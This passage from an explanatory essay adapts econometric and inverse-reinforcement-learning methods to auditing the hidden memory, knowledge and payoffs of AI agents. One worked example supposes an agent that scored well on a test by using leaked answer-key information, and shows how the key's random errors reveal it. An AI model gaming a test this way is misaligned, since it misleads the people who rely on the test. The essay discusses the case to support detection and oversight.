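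Heckman's method also assumes that hidden variables influence choices but are not influenced by earlier choices. He says he could not test this with his data, and he admits that his own application may violate it, because women may acquire skills on the job that the data don't record. A language-model agent violates this assumption whenever it rereads an unlogged note about one of its own decisions.

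### Memory as a state

Before deciding whether a hidden variable or memory explains the agent's behaviour, an auditor can ask which differences between histories help predict what the agent will do. The causal states introduced at the start capture these differences, because they are the coarsest grouping of histories that keeps all the information about future behaviour.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem covers the deterministic case. For a given set of strings, two strings are equivalent if every continuation puts both of them in the set or neither. A machine with finitely many states can recognise the set if and only if there are finitely many classes of equivalent strings, and the smallest such machine has one state for each class. For example, a support agent that escalates a customer's third complaint and every later one needs to distinguish only three kinds of history before each complaint,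 those with no earlier complaints, with one, and with two or more. *Lecture Notes on Automata, Languages, and Grammars* (2019) describes larger machines for the same task as remembering more than they need to. A language model with the full text of every complaint in its context also has more information than it needs, and its decisions reveal only the three classes.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) turns the theorem into a behavioural test. It examines models that continue sequences of moves in the board game Othello, where different sequences can lead to the same position. A model that tracks the position should allow the same continuations after each of those sequences, and it scores 1 if it always does. A model trained on artificially generated games scored 0.98, and one trained on championship games scored 0.00. The championship model therefore distinguished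 histories that are equivalent under the rules of the game. An auditor could test an agent similarly, by choosing two histories that ought to be equivalent and looking for a continuation after which the agent acts differently.

For agents that act randomly, the grouping depends on probabilities. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* explains that a biased coin has one causal state because past tosses don't help to predict later ones. The agent that repeats its last decision with probability 0.82 has two causal states after its first ticket, one for each possible last decision. The mixture of 0.9 and 0.1 types has infinitely many, one for each value of d, because each value implies different probabilities for the future. Crutchfield's *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) gives a mixture of two biased coins as an example of simple parts that combine to produce infinitely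 many causal states. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025), which applies the idea to systems with inputs and outputs, covers only finite sets of states, which excludes such mixtures.

One hidden variable with two values can produce the same behaviour as a counter with no upper limit. The causal states are the same in both cases, because they depend only on the probabilities of what the agent does. With unlimited logs, an auditor could find the states but could not tell which mechanism produced them. With limited logs, the auditor would not find all the states. The counting agent's escalation probability is 0.8989 when d is 3 and 0.8999 when d is 4, so a model with a handful of states would predict the agent's behaviour almost as well as a model with all of them.

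### Clearing and rewriting the history

An auditor who can run the agent can separate the mechanisms by giving it a ticket, clearing the conversation but leaving the confidential instruction in place, and then giving it another ticket. With the 0.9 and 0.1 instructions, the two decisions will match in 82% of pairs. The repeating agent and the counting agent lose their memory when the conversation is cleared, so their decisions will match in only 50%. A hundred pairs are enough to tell these rates apart, because the standard error is at most five percentage points.

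The conclusion depends on what the reset leaves in place. If the auditor starts a new run and the company draws a new instruction for each run, the match rate will be 50% under either explanation. If decisions still match after the conversation is cleared, the cause must lie outside the cleared text, but it could be an instruction, a model version or a memory file. If the hidden variable is a workload that changes from hour to hour, the auditor would need to do the resets in quick succession, before the workload changes.

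Replicates also help, because they let an auditor measure an agent's choice probabilities directly. For human subjects, *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* suggests asking people to state these probabilities as extra evidence. After a history with one escalation, the counting agent will escalate in 82% of replicates each time the auditor runs a set. With the hidden instructions, the rate will be 90% under one and 10% under the other, as long as the instruction stays fixed across the replicates in a set.

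The auditor can also write the agent's history and randomise its content. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent sees a record of two escalations or of two closed tickets. The counting agent will then escalate the next ticket with probability 0.89 after the escalations and 0.11 after the closed tickets, while an agent with hidden instructions will escalate half the time in both cases, on average across runs. Because the coin toss is independent of the instruction, a difference in escalation rates must come from what the agent read. Schmied and colleagues used this approach when they filled a model's prompt with random button presses. Unlike the theorems, it doesn't assume the agent's memory is limited, but the history must be believable, because an agent might react to records that lack the reasoning it normally writes.

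*ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used edited histories to find out which part of a stored record an agent responds to. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 records, each showing which of four ways of selecting training examples for a classifier had been chosen and the score it had earned. The model then chose one of the four for a new task. The researchers constructed 48 sets of histories in which simple rules, such as copying the latest record or picking the highest average score, would lead to different choices. They changed only one relationship in the records at a time.

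They ran every version twice because the model might answer differently even on identical input. They subtracted the average rate of disagreement between identical runs from the rate between versions. A result of 0 means the edit had no effect beyond ordinary variation.

| Edit to the history | Change in choices |
|---|---|
| Swap scores between strategies | 0.807 |
| Move strategy names to other records, leaving scores in place | 0.766 |
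| Move complete records to other positions | 0.000 |
| Rename strategies in both the history and the menu | 0.000 |
| Rename strategies in the history only | 1.000 |

The model's choices depended on which strategy had earned which score, not on the order of the records. They agreed with the highest average score in every case, before and after the scores were swapped, and with the latest record in only about a fifth of cases. For this decision, the model's relevant memory therefore amounted to four averages, and two histories with the same averages would belong to the same group. Those averages cover all 24 records, so describing the agent with a one-step memory would be wrong. Xu and colleagues limit the finding to the histories they tested and make no claim about the mechanism inside the model.

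The researchers trained five pairs of small memory systems. In each pair, one system added up the scores and the other processed the records in sequence. Both made exactly the same decisions on the original histories and with an empty memory, so comparing an agent with and without its memory would not have distinguished them. Moving complete records never changed the decisions of the systems that added, but it changed between 54% and 80% of the decisions of the sequential ones.

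The software that stores records can also make an agent's choices depend on the order in which the records arrive, even if the model ignores the order of what it reads. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a store that kept only the 16 most recently received records, loading the same events in a different order changed its choices at a corrected rate of 0.570. The order had almost no effect when the store instead kept an average for each kind of action.

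In a longer task, the false scores still affected the agent's final choice after it had gathered new evidence. GPT-6 Astra started with eight recorded trials, ran three experiments of its own and submitted a final design. Swapping scores in the original records changed the submitted design at a corrected rate of 0.875 and lowered its average test score from 0.618 to 0.359. A random search that started from the same false records scored 0.443. New evidence reduced the effect more in a test with 24 programming bugs, where swapping the recorded results of earlier patches changed the agent's first choice of patch in 60% of cases but its final choice in only 17%.

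## How can one test whether the agent knew a particular variable?

Editing an agent's history shows what it responds to now, but an auditor may also want to know what information the agent had when it made a past decision. Suppose the company investigates last year's support tickets and finds that some customers were committing fraud. The auditor notices that the agent had escalated many of those customers' tickets and wonders whether it had information about the fraud at the time.

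Economists have asked a similar question about students. People with the same schooling later earn very different amounts, and earnings alone don't show how much of that variation they foresaw as students. Cunha, Heckman and Navarro (2005), in *Separating uncertainty from heterogeneity in life cycle earnings*, infer this from the students' choices about college. If part of a person's later earnings predicts whether they went to college, and nothing else explains the link, the person must have known something about that part when they chose.

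### Later outcomes that predict earlier choices

Let ρ be what a person gains from schooling, and write it as η + ν, where η is the part the person knows when choosing and ν is the part that emerges later. In the paper's simplest model, the person's schooling is

S = λ₀ + λ₁η + λ₂ν + λ₃Z + τ,

where Z stands for recorded influences such as local tuition fees and τ for unrecorded ones. People can't act on something they don't know, so λ₂ should be zero.

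The economist doesn't know how to divide ρ into η and ν, and so starts with a guess, a candidate list I of things the person might have known. The next step is to predict the gain from I as well as possible and subtract the prediction from the actual gain:

V = gain − E(gain | I).

If V helps predict the choices of people with the same I, the list is missing something that people knew and acted on.

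In the fraud example, let I be the amount and the account type. Suppose that among tickets with the same amount and account type, the agent escalated 40% of those from customers later found to be fraudulent and 20% of the rest. The agent may have had access to a fraud database. Or it may only have read suspicious wording in the tickets, which is evidence of fraud but not the result of an investigation. The escalations may also have led to the discoveries, because staff look more closely at tickets that reach them.

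Cunha and colleagues face the same difficulty, because going to college changes what people earn. To calculate someone's gain, they would need that person's earnings with and without college, but each person has only one of the two. Ability complicates the calculation further, since it may both raise earnings and make studying easier.

They deal with this by assuming that a few hidden traits, called factors, account for all the unexplained links between test scores, college choices and earnings. With one factor θ, the unexplained parts of high-school earnings, college earnings and the inclination to go to college are

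U₀ = α₀θ + ε₀, U₁ = α₁θ + ε₁ and U_I = α_Iθ + ε_I,

where the ε terms are independent of θ and of each other. After correcting for who chooses which path, the economist can estimate the covariance of U₀ with U_I, which is α₀α_I times the variance of θ, and that of U₁ with U_I, which is α₁α_I times the same variance. Once the economist fixes the scale of θ, for example by tying it to a test score, these covariances reveal α₀ and α₁. They therefore also reveal how the two kinds of earnings are related, although no one has both.

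The economist can then check which factors influence the choice. If a factor affects both later earnings and the choice, people knew about it and acted on it. If it affects only later earnings, they may not have known about it, or they may have had no reason to act on it. Cunha and colleagues write, "We can only test for what the agent knows and acts on." For example, a trait that raises earnings equally with and without college, and doesn't change the cost of studying, gives even a fully informed person no reason to prefer either.

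### What students knew at nineteen

They applied the method to white American men who had finished either high school or college, combining two surveys to cover earnings from age 19 to 65. Three factors were enough to fit the data. The first reflects performance on five cognitive tests, and the third affects earnings only from age 39. The men's choices about college were consistent with them knowing the first two factors and their own costs of attending. Adding the third factor or the remaining earnings shocks did not help explain who went to college, so the researchers treat these as unknown to the men when they chose.

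The paper gives two figures for how much of the variation in returns to college people could forecast, about 60% in its abstract and almost 48% in its results. On either figure, an observer who treated all the variation as luck would be badly wrong. If people had also known the part they couldn't forecast, about 25% of the high-school graduates would have chosen college, and about 31% of the college graduates would have stopped after high school.

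These results depend on assumptions about what people were trying to achieve. The model assumes that they could insure against individual risks and maximised expected lifetime income minus the costs of college. It estimates that the average man who stopped at high school would have earned $969,000 over his lifetime with a college degree instead of $606,000, discounting later income at 3% a year. The model can explain why these men didn't go to college only if the non-financial costs, such as a dislike of studying, were large. Cunha and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of these costs could also include the effect of mistaken expectations.

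### Testing an assumption about what firms know

In *What Do Exporters Know?*, Dickstein and Morales (2018) assume that firms know certain variables, then test whether any plausible costs could reconcile the firms' choices with that assumption. In their model, a firm exports to a country if it expects to make a profit there. The profit is a fifth of the firm's revenue there, minus a fixed cost that depends on distance and on a payoff shock the researchers can't observe. The researchers estimate afterwards how much each firm could have sold in each country, including those it didn't export to.

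They can't observe what each firm expected to sell, so they assume rational expectations. This means that firms make the best use of whatever they know. Their forecasts can be wrong, but the errors must average zero among firms that share any piece of known information. If Z is something the firms know, then

E(actual revenue − forecast revenue | Z) = 0.

For example, firms that know last year's demand in Japan can't be systematically too optimistic whenever that demand was high.

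An invented example shows how this leads to a test. Suppose every firm forecasts a profit of 3 before fixed costs, but actual profit before fixed costs is 2 in weak markets and 4 in strong ones, which are equally common. The fixed cost is c plus a logistic shock with scale 1, so the odds that a firm exports are exp(3 − c). Half the firms export, so the odds are 1 and the true c is 3. The researchers see the actual profits of 2 and 4 but don't know the forecast of 3.

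The exponential curve bends upwards, so its average over the actual profits is at least its value at the average profit. Replacing the forecast with the actual profits therefore gives an inequality instead of an equation:

(exp(2 − c) + exp(4 − c)) / 2 ≥ 1, which implies c ≤ 3.43.

The same reasoning applied to the odds of staying out gives

(exp(c − 2) + exp(c − 4)) / 2 ≥ 1, which implies c ≥ 2.57.

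The researchers have bounded the cost without knowing what the firms expected.

Now suppose the researchers wrongly assume that firms knew which markets would be strong. The forecast errors must then average zero in strong and weak markets separately, so the inequalities must hold in each. In strong markets, half the firms export and the profit is 4, so both inequalities hold only if c is 4. In weak markets, they hold only if c is 2. No single cost satisfies all the inequalities, so the researchers reject the assumption.

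The example takes the scale of the shock as given. If the scale could be anything, a very large one would fit the choices almost as well, because profit would hardly affect anyone's decision. Firms that knew about demand but barely responded to it would look much like firms that didn't know. In a 2015 draft, Dickstein and Morales cite a result by the economist Charles Manski that different assumptions about information can fit the same choices equally well if the payoffs are interpreted differently in each case. So a false assumption about information can pass the test.

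The published version estimates the scale along with the costs and adds a second set of inequalities. These use the fact that firms export only if they expect to profit from it, and correct for exporters' tendency to have low unrecorded costs. In the food industry, the odds inequalities alone put the extra cost of exporting 10,000 kilometres farther between $6,800 and $485,000. Using both sets narrows the range to $36,400 to $80,200.

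### Large and small exporters

Dickstein and Morales used records from 1995 to 2005 on 266 chemical firms and 372 food firms in Chile. They first tested the assumption that every firm knew at least the distance to each country and, for the previous year, Chile's total exports there and its own domestic sales. They could not reject this assumption in either industry, with p-values of 0.111 for chemicals and 0.980 for food. A small p-value means the data would be surprising if the assumption and the model were both correct. They did reject the assumption that firms could foresee their export revenue, apart from shocks specific to each firm and country, with p-values of 0.023 for chemicals and below 0.001 for food.

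They then returned to the first three variables and added last year's market conditions in each country, summarised in one number for how much a firm could sell there relative to its sales at home. They counted a firm as large if its domestic sales were above the median. The p-values below are adjusted for the number of tests.

| Firms | Chemicals | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Large, exported to the country last year | 0.418 | 1 |
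| Large, did not export there last year | 0.418 | 0.190 |
| Small, exported to the country last year | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Small, did not export there last year | below 0.001 | 0.075 |

At the 5% level, the test did not reject the hypothesis that large firms knew the market conditions, even in countries where those firms had not exported the year before. It rejected the same hypothesis for small firms in three of the four cases.

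The results for large firms don't prove that those firms knew. A test with few observations or wide bounds can fail to detect ignorance. A variable unrelated to revenue would also pass, whether or not firms knew it, because forecast errors would average zero at every value of the variable. Dickstein and Morales therefore first checked that each variable they tested helped to predict revenue.

The results for small firms are stronger evidence, though a rejection could mean either that the firms lacked the assumed information or that the model is wrong. To separate these explanations, the researchers kept the model the same and changed only the assumed information. The model passed with the first three variables and failed when they added market conditions, which suggests that small firms did not know those conditions. But the model would also fail if firms knew the conditions and reacted to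 them too strongly, because their forecast errors would then vary with the conditions.

A wrong assumption about what firms know also distorts estimates of the costs they weigh. For chemical exports to Argentina, the estimated average fixed cost is $868,000 if firms are assumed to foresee their revenue, $349,000 if they are assumed to know only the three basic variables, and between $80,000 and $103,000 if they are assumed to know at least those three. When a firm stays out of a market because it didn't foresee a good year, an analyst who assumes it did will infer that a very high cost kept it out.

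### Choices that no accurate prediction can explain

Sometimes the variable is in the decision-maker's file, and one needs to test whether their choices reflect what it predicts. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) derives a test for systematic prediction mistakes by people such as doctors, managers and judges deciding on pretrial release. Researchers usually know neither the decision-makers' preferences nor all the information they have, so the test has to allow for both unknowns.

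A simplified bail case with invented numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose a judge releases defendants whose risk of missing their court date seems below some threshold, and detains the rest. The judge may notice things in court that aren't in the file. Among the younger defendants the judge releases, 30% miss their court date, while 20% of the older defendants the judge detains would have missed theirs.

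If the judge's risk estimates are accurate on average, the threshold must be at least 30%, because everyone released has an estimated risk at or below it. It must also be at most 20%, because everyone detained has an estimated risk at or above it. No threshold meets both conditions, whatever the judge noticed in court. The judge is therefore misjudging risk, unless the threshold depends on age, for example because the judge is deliberately more lenient with young defendants.

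The 20% figure is also hard to obtain, because nobody sees whether a detained defendant would have turned up. Researchers might estimate it from similar defendants released by more lenient judges. A company that uses an AI agent to approve loans could get the equivalent figure more directly by approving a random sample of the applications the agent rejects and recording how many of those borrowers repay.

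### Applying the tests to AI agents

Rational expectations are harder to defend for a language-model agent than for an exporter. A firm that keeps overestimating foreign demand loses money and so has a reason to correct its forecasts, but the support agent may never learn what happened after it closed a ticket. Suppose it reads the amount on every ticket but consistently overestimates how often high-amount disputes turn into formal complaints. Its forecast errors would then vary with the amount, and an auditor using Dickstein and Morales's method could wrongly conclude that it didn't know the amount. The auditor would also need a model of the agent's payoffs, and the agent may not have stable ones.

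The auditor needs neither assumption if someone drew the variable at random, independently of everything the company gave the agent. As with the randomised histories, a clear relationship between the variable and the agent's choices then shows that some information about the variable reached the agent, regardless of the agent's goals or forecasting ability.

Suppose an agent takes a test of 1,000 questions with four options each, and an auditor suspects it had the answer key. A high score is weak evidence, because a capable agent can work out the answers. The auditor later learns that a clerk typing the key made 40 errors at random, each time marking a randomly chosen wrong option as correct. Nothing in the questions reveals these errors. On those 40 questions, the agent chose the correct answer 11 times, the wrong answer in the key 28 times and another wrong answer once.

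Without information about the key, the agent would have no reason to prefer the key's wrong option to the other two. About 10 of its 29 wrong answers would then match the key, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. In fact, 28 matched, which is more than seven standard deviations higher. The auditor can conclude that information about the key influenced the agent's answers.

The auditor can't conclude that the agent opened the file containing the key. The key may have been published and become part of the model's training data, or the agent may have saved it in a memory file during an earlier run. The answers also don't show whether the agent recognised the information as an answer key or meant to cheat. The argument also depends on the key's errors being random. If they came from a popular textbook, the model could have learned them from that book without access to the key.

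If only 10 of the 29 wrong answers had matched the key, the auditor could not have concluded that the agent lacked access to it, because the agent might have ignored the key or consulted it only on questions it found difficult.

An auditor who can rerun the test can narrow down the source of the agent's information by putting new random errors in the answer key. If the agent's wrong answers match the new errors, it is getting information from the current key during the test. If they still match the old ones, the information comes from somewhere else, such as the model's training data or a saved memory.

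## Can behaviour separate what the agent values from what it expects?

An auditor may show that information about a variable affects an agent's choices and still not know why. The agent may care about the variable itself, or it may use the variable to predict something else it cares about.

Suppose the support agent escalates 80% of tickets from business accounts and 20% of those from private customers. If it closes a ticket, the customer may complain formally the next day, but escalated tickets never lead to complaints. The agent may just want to avoid complaints. Suppose a complaint lowers its utility by 10, escalating a ticket lowers it by 3.1, and its discount factor is 0.9. It expects 50% of closed business tickets and 19% of closed private ones to lead to complaints. Closing a ticket then lowers its expected utility by 0.9 × 10 × 0.5 = 4.5 for a business account and 0.9 × 10 × 0.19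 = 1.71 for a private customer. With a shock scale of 1, the logit formula gives escalation rates of 80% and 20%.

An agent that didn't care about complaints would behave identically if it assigned a penalty of 4.5 to closing a business ticket and 1.71 to closing a private one. So would an agent that minded complaints twice as much and thought them half as likely. We can infer from the policy only the total penalty for closing each kind of ticket, relative to escalating it.

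### From choices to payoffs

In 1993, the economists Hotz and Miller showed how to work backwards from choice probabilities to the values of actions. Taking logs of the logit formula gives

σ log [π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′),

where Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s. In the two-state engine example, the manager replaces a high-mileage engine with probability 0.534, and σ is 0.5. Replacing it is therefore worth 0.5 × log(0.534 / 0.466) = 0.068 more than keeping it.

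This difference mixes this month's payoff with everything the manager expects later. To separate them, the auditor needs to know the discount factor and the transition probabilities, meaning the chance of each next state after each action. Even then, the choices don't fully determine the payoffs. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that with n states and k actions, a policy contains n(k − 1) free numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The payoffs contain nk, so one number per state remains undetermined. The units are also arbitrary, because doubling σ and every payoff leaves the choices unchanged.

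### Payoffs that fit equally well

Let h be any function that assigns a number to each state (in this section, h does not stand for a history). Define new payoffs

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where the expectation is over the next state s′ after action a in state s. Researchers in machine learning call this change reward shaping, and it never alters the policy. Kang gives a short proof. If Q and V solve the Bellman equation for r, then Q − h and V − h solve it for r_h, because the expected values of h cancel. Every action in state s loses the same amount, h(s), so the differences between actions stay the same.

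Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone do not identify payoffs, and in 2002 Magnac and Thesmar worked out how much choices leave undetermined. For a given discount factor, transition probabilities and shock distribution, two sets of payoffs imply the same policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term, which is the discounted expected value of some function of the next state minus that function's value at the current state.

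Setting h to −10 once a complaint has arrived and to 0 otherwise turns one explanation of the support agent into the other. The payoff from a complaint changes from −10 to −10 + 10 = 0, and the payoff from closing a business ticket changes from 0 to 0.9 × 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5. The payoffs no longer depend on complaints but now depend on the account type, because it predicts complaints.

A variable can also enter the payoffs without affecting behaviour. If h is 1 for red buses and 0 for others, and buses never change colour, every payoff for a red bus falls by 0.1, but colour still doesn't affect the manager's choices. An auditor therefore can't tell whether the agent cares about a variable by checking whether it appears in the estimated payoff function. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people choose routes and activities, warns that when the data omit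 a state, the estimated payoffs can absorb the person's beliefs and constraints.

The table gives three sets of payoffs for the engine example. All three imply that the manager replaces 10% of low-mileage engines and 53% of high-mileage ones each month.

| Mileage | Action | Original payoffs | Equal running costs | Log-probability payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | keep | 1.00 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
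| low | replace | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.17 |
| high | keep | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.38 |
| high | replace | −0.50 | 0.95 | −0.31 |

With the original payoffs, old engines cost more to run. The column with equal running costs uses h(low) = 0 and h(high) = −1.45. In that column, mileage doesn't affect the payoff from keeping an engine, but the manager gains from replacing an old one. The last column sets h equal to the value function V, which turns each payoff into σ log π(a | s). An earlier section showed that payoffs of this form fit any policy that gives every action a positive probability.

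The three sets of payoffs predict different behaviour if the transition probabilities change. Suppose the company puts low-mileage buses on such light work that they never reach high mileage, and nothing else changes. Solving the Bellman equation again with the original payoffs gives monthly replacement rates of 5% at low mileage and 75% at high mileage. With equal running costs, the rates are 16% and 32%. With the log-probability payoffs, they stay at 10% and 53%, because every state has a value of zero and the transition probabilities therefore don't affect the choice.

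Some conclusions are the same for all three. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that an analyst can use the log-probability payoffs to compare the total payoffs of different policies, as long as the transition probabilities stay the same. In the engine example, starting from low mileage, always keeping the engine is worth 1.89 less than replacing it whenever its mileage is high. This difference, which leaves out the shocks, is the same in every column of the table. An auditor can therefore work out how much worse the manager would find a different policy without knowing what the manager values.

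### Restrictions that identify the payoffs

Economists usually solve the problem by assuming that they know the payoff of one action in every state. Suppose an economist knows that replacing an engine pays −0.5 at either mileage. A replaced engine always has low mileage next month, so

V(s) = −0.5 + 0.9 × V(low) − 0.5 × log π(replace | s).

At low mileage, this equation has one unknown and gives V(low) = 6.67. It then gives V(high) = 5.82. The economist can now use the choice probabilities to calculate the value of keeping an engine, then subtract the expected future value to recover the original payoffs of 1.0 and 0.2.

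Kang describes this assumption as a normalisation, not a restriction, because it can accommodate any policy. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both are right, but for different purposes. A wrong assumption about the payoff from replacement does no harm if the economist only wants to reproduce the manager's current behaviour, but it can make predictions about new conditions wrong, as happened with the lighter workload. Rust at least knew the price of a new engine, whereas an auditor has no such figure for how much a language model disvalues escalating a ticket.

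Another approach is to assume that some variable affects what happens next but not the current payoff. Suppose the company announces that engines will cost more next month. The announcement doesn't change this month's costs, so a manager who responds by replacing engines early must care about the future. Magnac and Thesmar used this kind of restriction to identify the discount factor. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2022) extends the idea to people who give extra weight to the present, using pairs of actions with equal current payoffs and the way choices change over time. The reverse assumption is that a variable affects payoffs but not transitions, so it can't help the agent forecast the results of its actions. For the support agent, however, making either assumption about the account type would presuppose the answer to the auditor's question.

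The data can sometimes reject a restriction on payoffs, such as the assumption that they depend on the state but not on the action. Cao and colleagues show that no such payoffs exist for some policies, and give a condition under which they are unique up to a constant when they do exist. None exist in the engine example, because explaining the manager's choices at low mileage would require high mileage to be worth 2.48 more than low mileage, while explaining the choices at high mileage would require it to be worth 0.08 less.

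### Watching the agent in two environments

If the consequences of the agent's actions change but its payoffs don't, the auditor may not need to assume any of the payoffs. In the engine example, once the buses have lighter work, a low-mileage engine leads to low mileage next month whether the manager keeps or replaces it, so the choice depends only on this month's payoffs. A replacement rate of 4.7% then implies that the payoff from keeping the engine is 0.5 × log(0.953 / 0.047) = 1.5 higher than the payoff from replacing it.

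Before the change, the rate was 9.7%, which corresponds to a difference of only 1.116. The remaining 0.384 is the discounted loss from a 50% chance of reaching high mileage, so high mileage must be worth 0.384 / (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.85 less than low mileage. The auditor can then calculate the rest of the payoffs, up to a constant added to all of them.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Let E₁ and E₂ be expectations in the two environments, and β₁ and β₂ the discount factors. Two environments are enough if the equation

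v(s) − β₁ E₁[v(s′)] = w(s) − β₂ E₂[w(s′)] for every state s and action a

holds only when v or w is constant. In practice, the agent's actions must have sufficiently varied effects on what happens next. If this condition only just holds, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can produce large errors in the payoffs.

An auditor could test the support agent in a setting where closed tickets never lead to complaints. If the agent escalates tickets to avoid complaints, its escalation rate should fall to about 4% for both kinds of customer. If it dislikes closing business tickets whether or not complaints follow, the rates should stay at 80% and 20%. But the rates would also stay the same if the agent didn't believe complaints had stopped. And if the auditor uses the prompt to tell the agent about the change, the wording might affect what the agent values as well as what it expects.

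### Wrong assumptions about how the agent chooses

These methods also assume that the auditor knows how the agent turns its payoffs and expectations into choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions on how far behaviour can depart from the standard models of choice before the inferred payoffs mislead.

A wrong value of σ does little damage, because it rescales the payoffs without changing how they rank policies. If the auditor only wants to know which policy is best, the version of the logit formula that treats departures from the best action as mistakes works even if the agent doesn't follow the formula exactly. The agent only has to give every action some chance and the best action the highest chance. A model in which the agent always takes the best action fails if the agent ever takes a different one.

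Errors in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are more serious. If actions affect what happens next, either error will make the payoffs inferred under any of the standard models favour the wrong policy for some agents.

Suppose an auditor correctly assumes that the reward for replacing an engine is −0.5, but wrongly assumes that the manager ignores the future. At high mileage, replacing is worth 0.068 more than keeping, so the auditor concludes that the reward for keeping an old engine is −0.57, when it is actually 0.2. The manager replaces old engines partly because of what they will cost later, and the auditor mistakes that forecast for a dislike of running them. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly assume an agent that ignores the future.

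Even one-off choices raise this problem. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies people comparing pairs of options, and writes the log odds of choosing option i over option j as

m(vᵢ − vⱼ) + d,

where v is how much the person values each option, m is how much attention they pay to the difference, and d is a default tendency to choose i. If someone chooses i 80% of the time, the log odds are 1.39. With m = 1, they may value i more by 1.39 and have no default. They may also value j more by 1 and have a default of 2.39 towards i. The paper proves that some set of defaults can reconcile any values with the observed choices, so more comparisons of the same kind don't help.

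*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's preferences together with the process that turns them into choices. It uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior probability for each combination of preferences and process, then updates it according to how well that combination predicts the choices. The estimated preferences therefore reflect uncertainty about the process, which is better than assuming a single process. But if two combinations predict the choices equally well, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior.

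### Recovering expectations when the goal is known

An auditor who knows what the agent is trying to achieve can infer what it expects. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that servers want to win the game and have no other reason to prefer one serve direction over another. With further assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs, they could infer from the servers' choices how the servers thought direction affected their chances of winning.

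*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for agents that accept goals as instructions. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and doesn't randomise. Each goal consists of one or more alternative sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

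Under these conditions, the auditor can use the agent's choices to estimate the probability P of any transition. The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For example, if P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points with goals of up to 100 steps and 2.4 points with goals of up to 1,000 steps.

The test offers the agent a choice between two predictions. Suppose an auditor wants to know how likely an agent thinks it is that a low-mileage engine will reach high mileage within a month. The agent first presses button A or button B, and must then keep a low-mileage engine on 100 separate occasions. If it pressed A, it succeeds if at most k of those engines reach high mileage the next month, and if it pressed B, it succeeds if more than k do. The auditor repeats the test with different values of k. If the true probability is 0.5, a capable agent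 will press B when k is 30 and A when k is 70. The value of k at which it switches, divided by 100, estimates the probability.

The result requires long goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is only good at achieving things in the next step, its choices can't be used to bound any individual transition probability.

The experiments tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every depth tested, which violates the theorem's conditions. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth the agents had learned to handle.

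*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, as language models usually do. The auditor then looks for the value of k at which A becomes more likely than B, and could estimate those probabilities from replicates. The proof requires δ below one half, because an agent that always pressed A or B at random would achieve at least half the best possible chance of success while revealing nothing.

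The theorem still holds if the agent sees only part of the state, or even none of it. Because the goals have no deadline, the agent can make its initial choice, then act at random and still eventually complete the required occasions. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking longer might make the result false. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it may not need to know the underlying probabilities.

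Richens and colleagues' main theorem recovers the true transition probabilities, because an agent with badly wrong expectations would fail too often to meet the theorem's conditions. An auditor may be more interested in the agent's mistaken expectations. The same method recovers the agent's own expectations, right or wrong, if the auditor assumes the agent has a consistent model of the world and pursues each goal nearly as well as that model allows. Neither version shows how the agent uses the information, for instance whether it plans.

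Both versions also assume that the agent pursues only the goal the auditor sets. If a language model disliked wearing out engines, it might press A even when it expected to fail, and the auditor would underestimate the probability the model assigned to high mileage. Swapping the buttons would reveal a preference for one of them, but not a preference about the engines.

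## What do randomised experiments on AI agents show?

If an auditor can run an agent, they can find out which features change its choices by setting the features at random and comparing the choices. They don't have to work out what the agent values or expects.

In the earlier log of 1,000 tickets, nearly all the high-amount tickets came from businesses. An agent that responded only to the account type, escalating 80% of business tickets and 20% of the rest, would therefore seem to respond to the amount. If the auditor instead takes the same tickets and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether it shows a high or a low amount, businesses will account for about 48% of both groups. The agent will then escalate about 49% of each group, and the difference between the two rates will have a standard error of about three percentage points. On average, the coin toss also balances every other feature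 of the tickets, including those the auditor never recorded.

### From job applications to conjoint experiments

Economists have used random assignment to study employers, whose reasoning they can't inspect either. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago newspapers, and randomly gave each résumé a white-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Employers called back 50% more often when the name sounded white, and a better résumé raised callbacks more for white-sounding names than for African-American-sounding ones.

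An auditor usually wants to test several features at once. In a conjoint experiment, researchers randomise every attribute of every option and ask people to choose between the options. Marketing researchers had long used such experiments. In 2014, *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, by Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, defined what has become the standard measure of an attribute's influence, the average marginal component effect (here, the "average effect").

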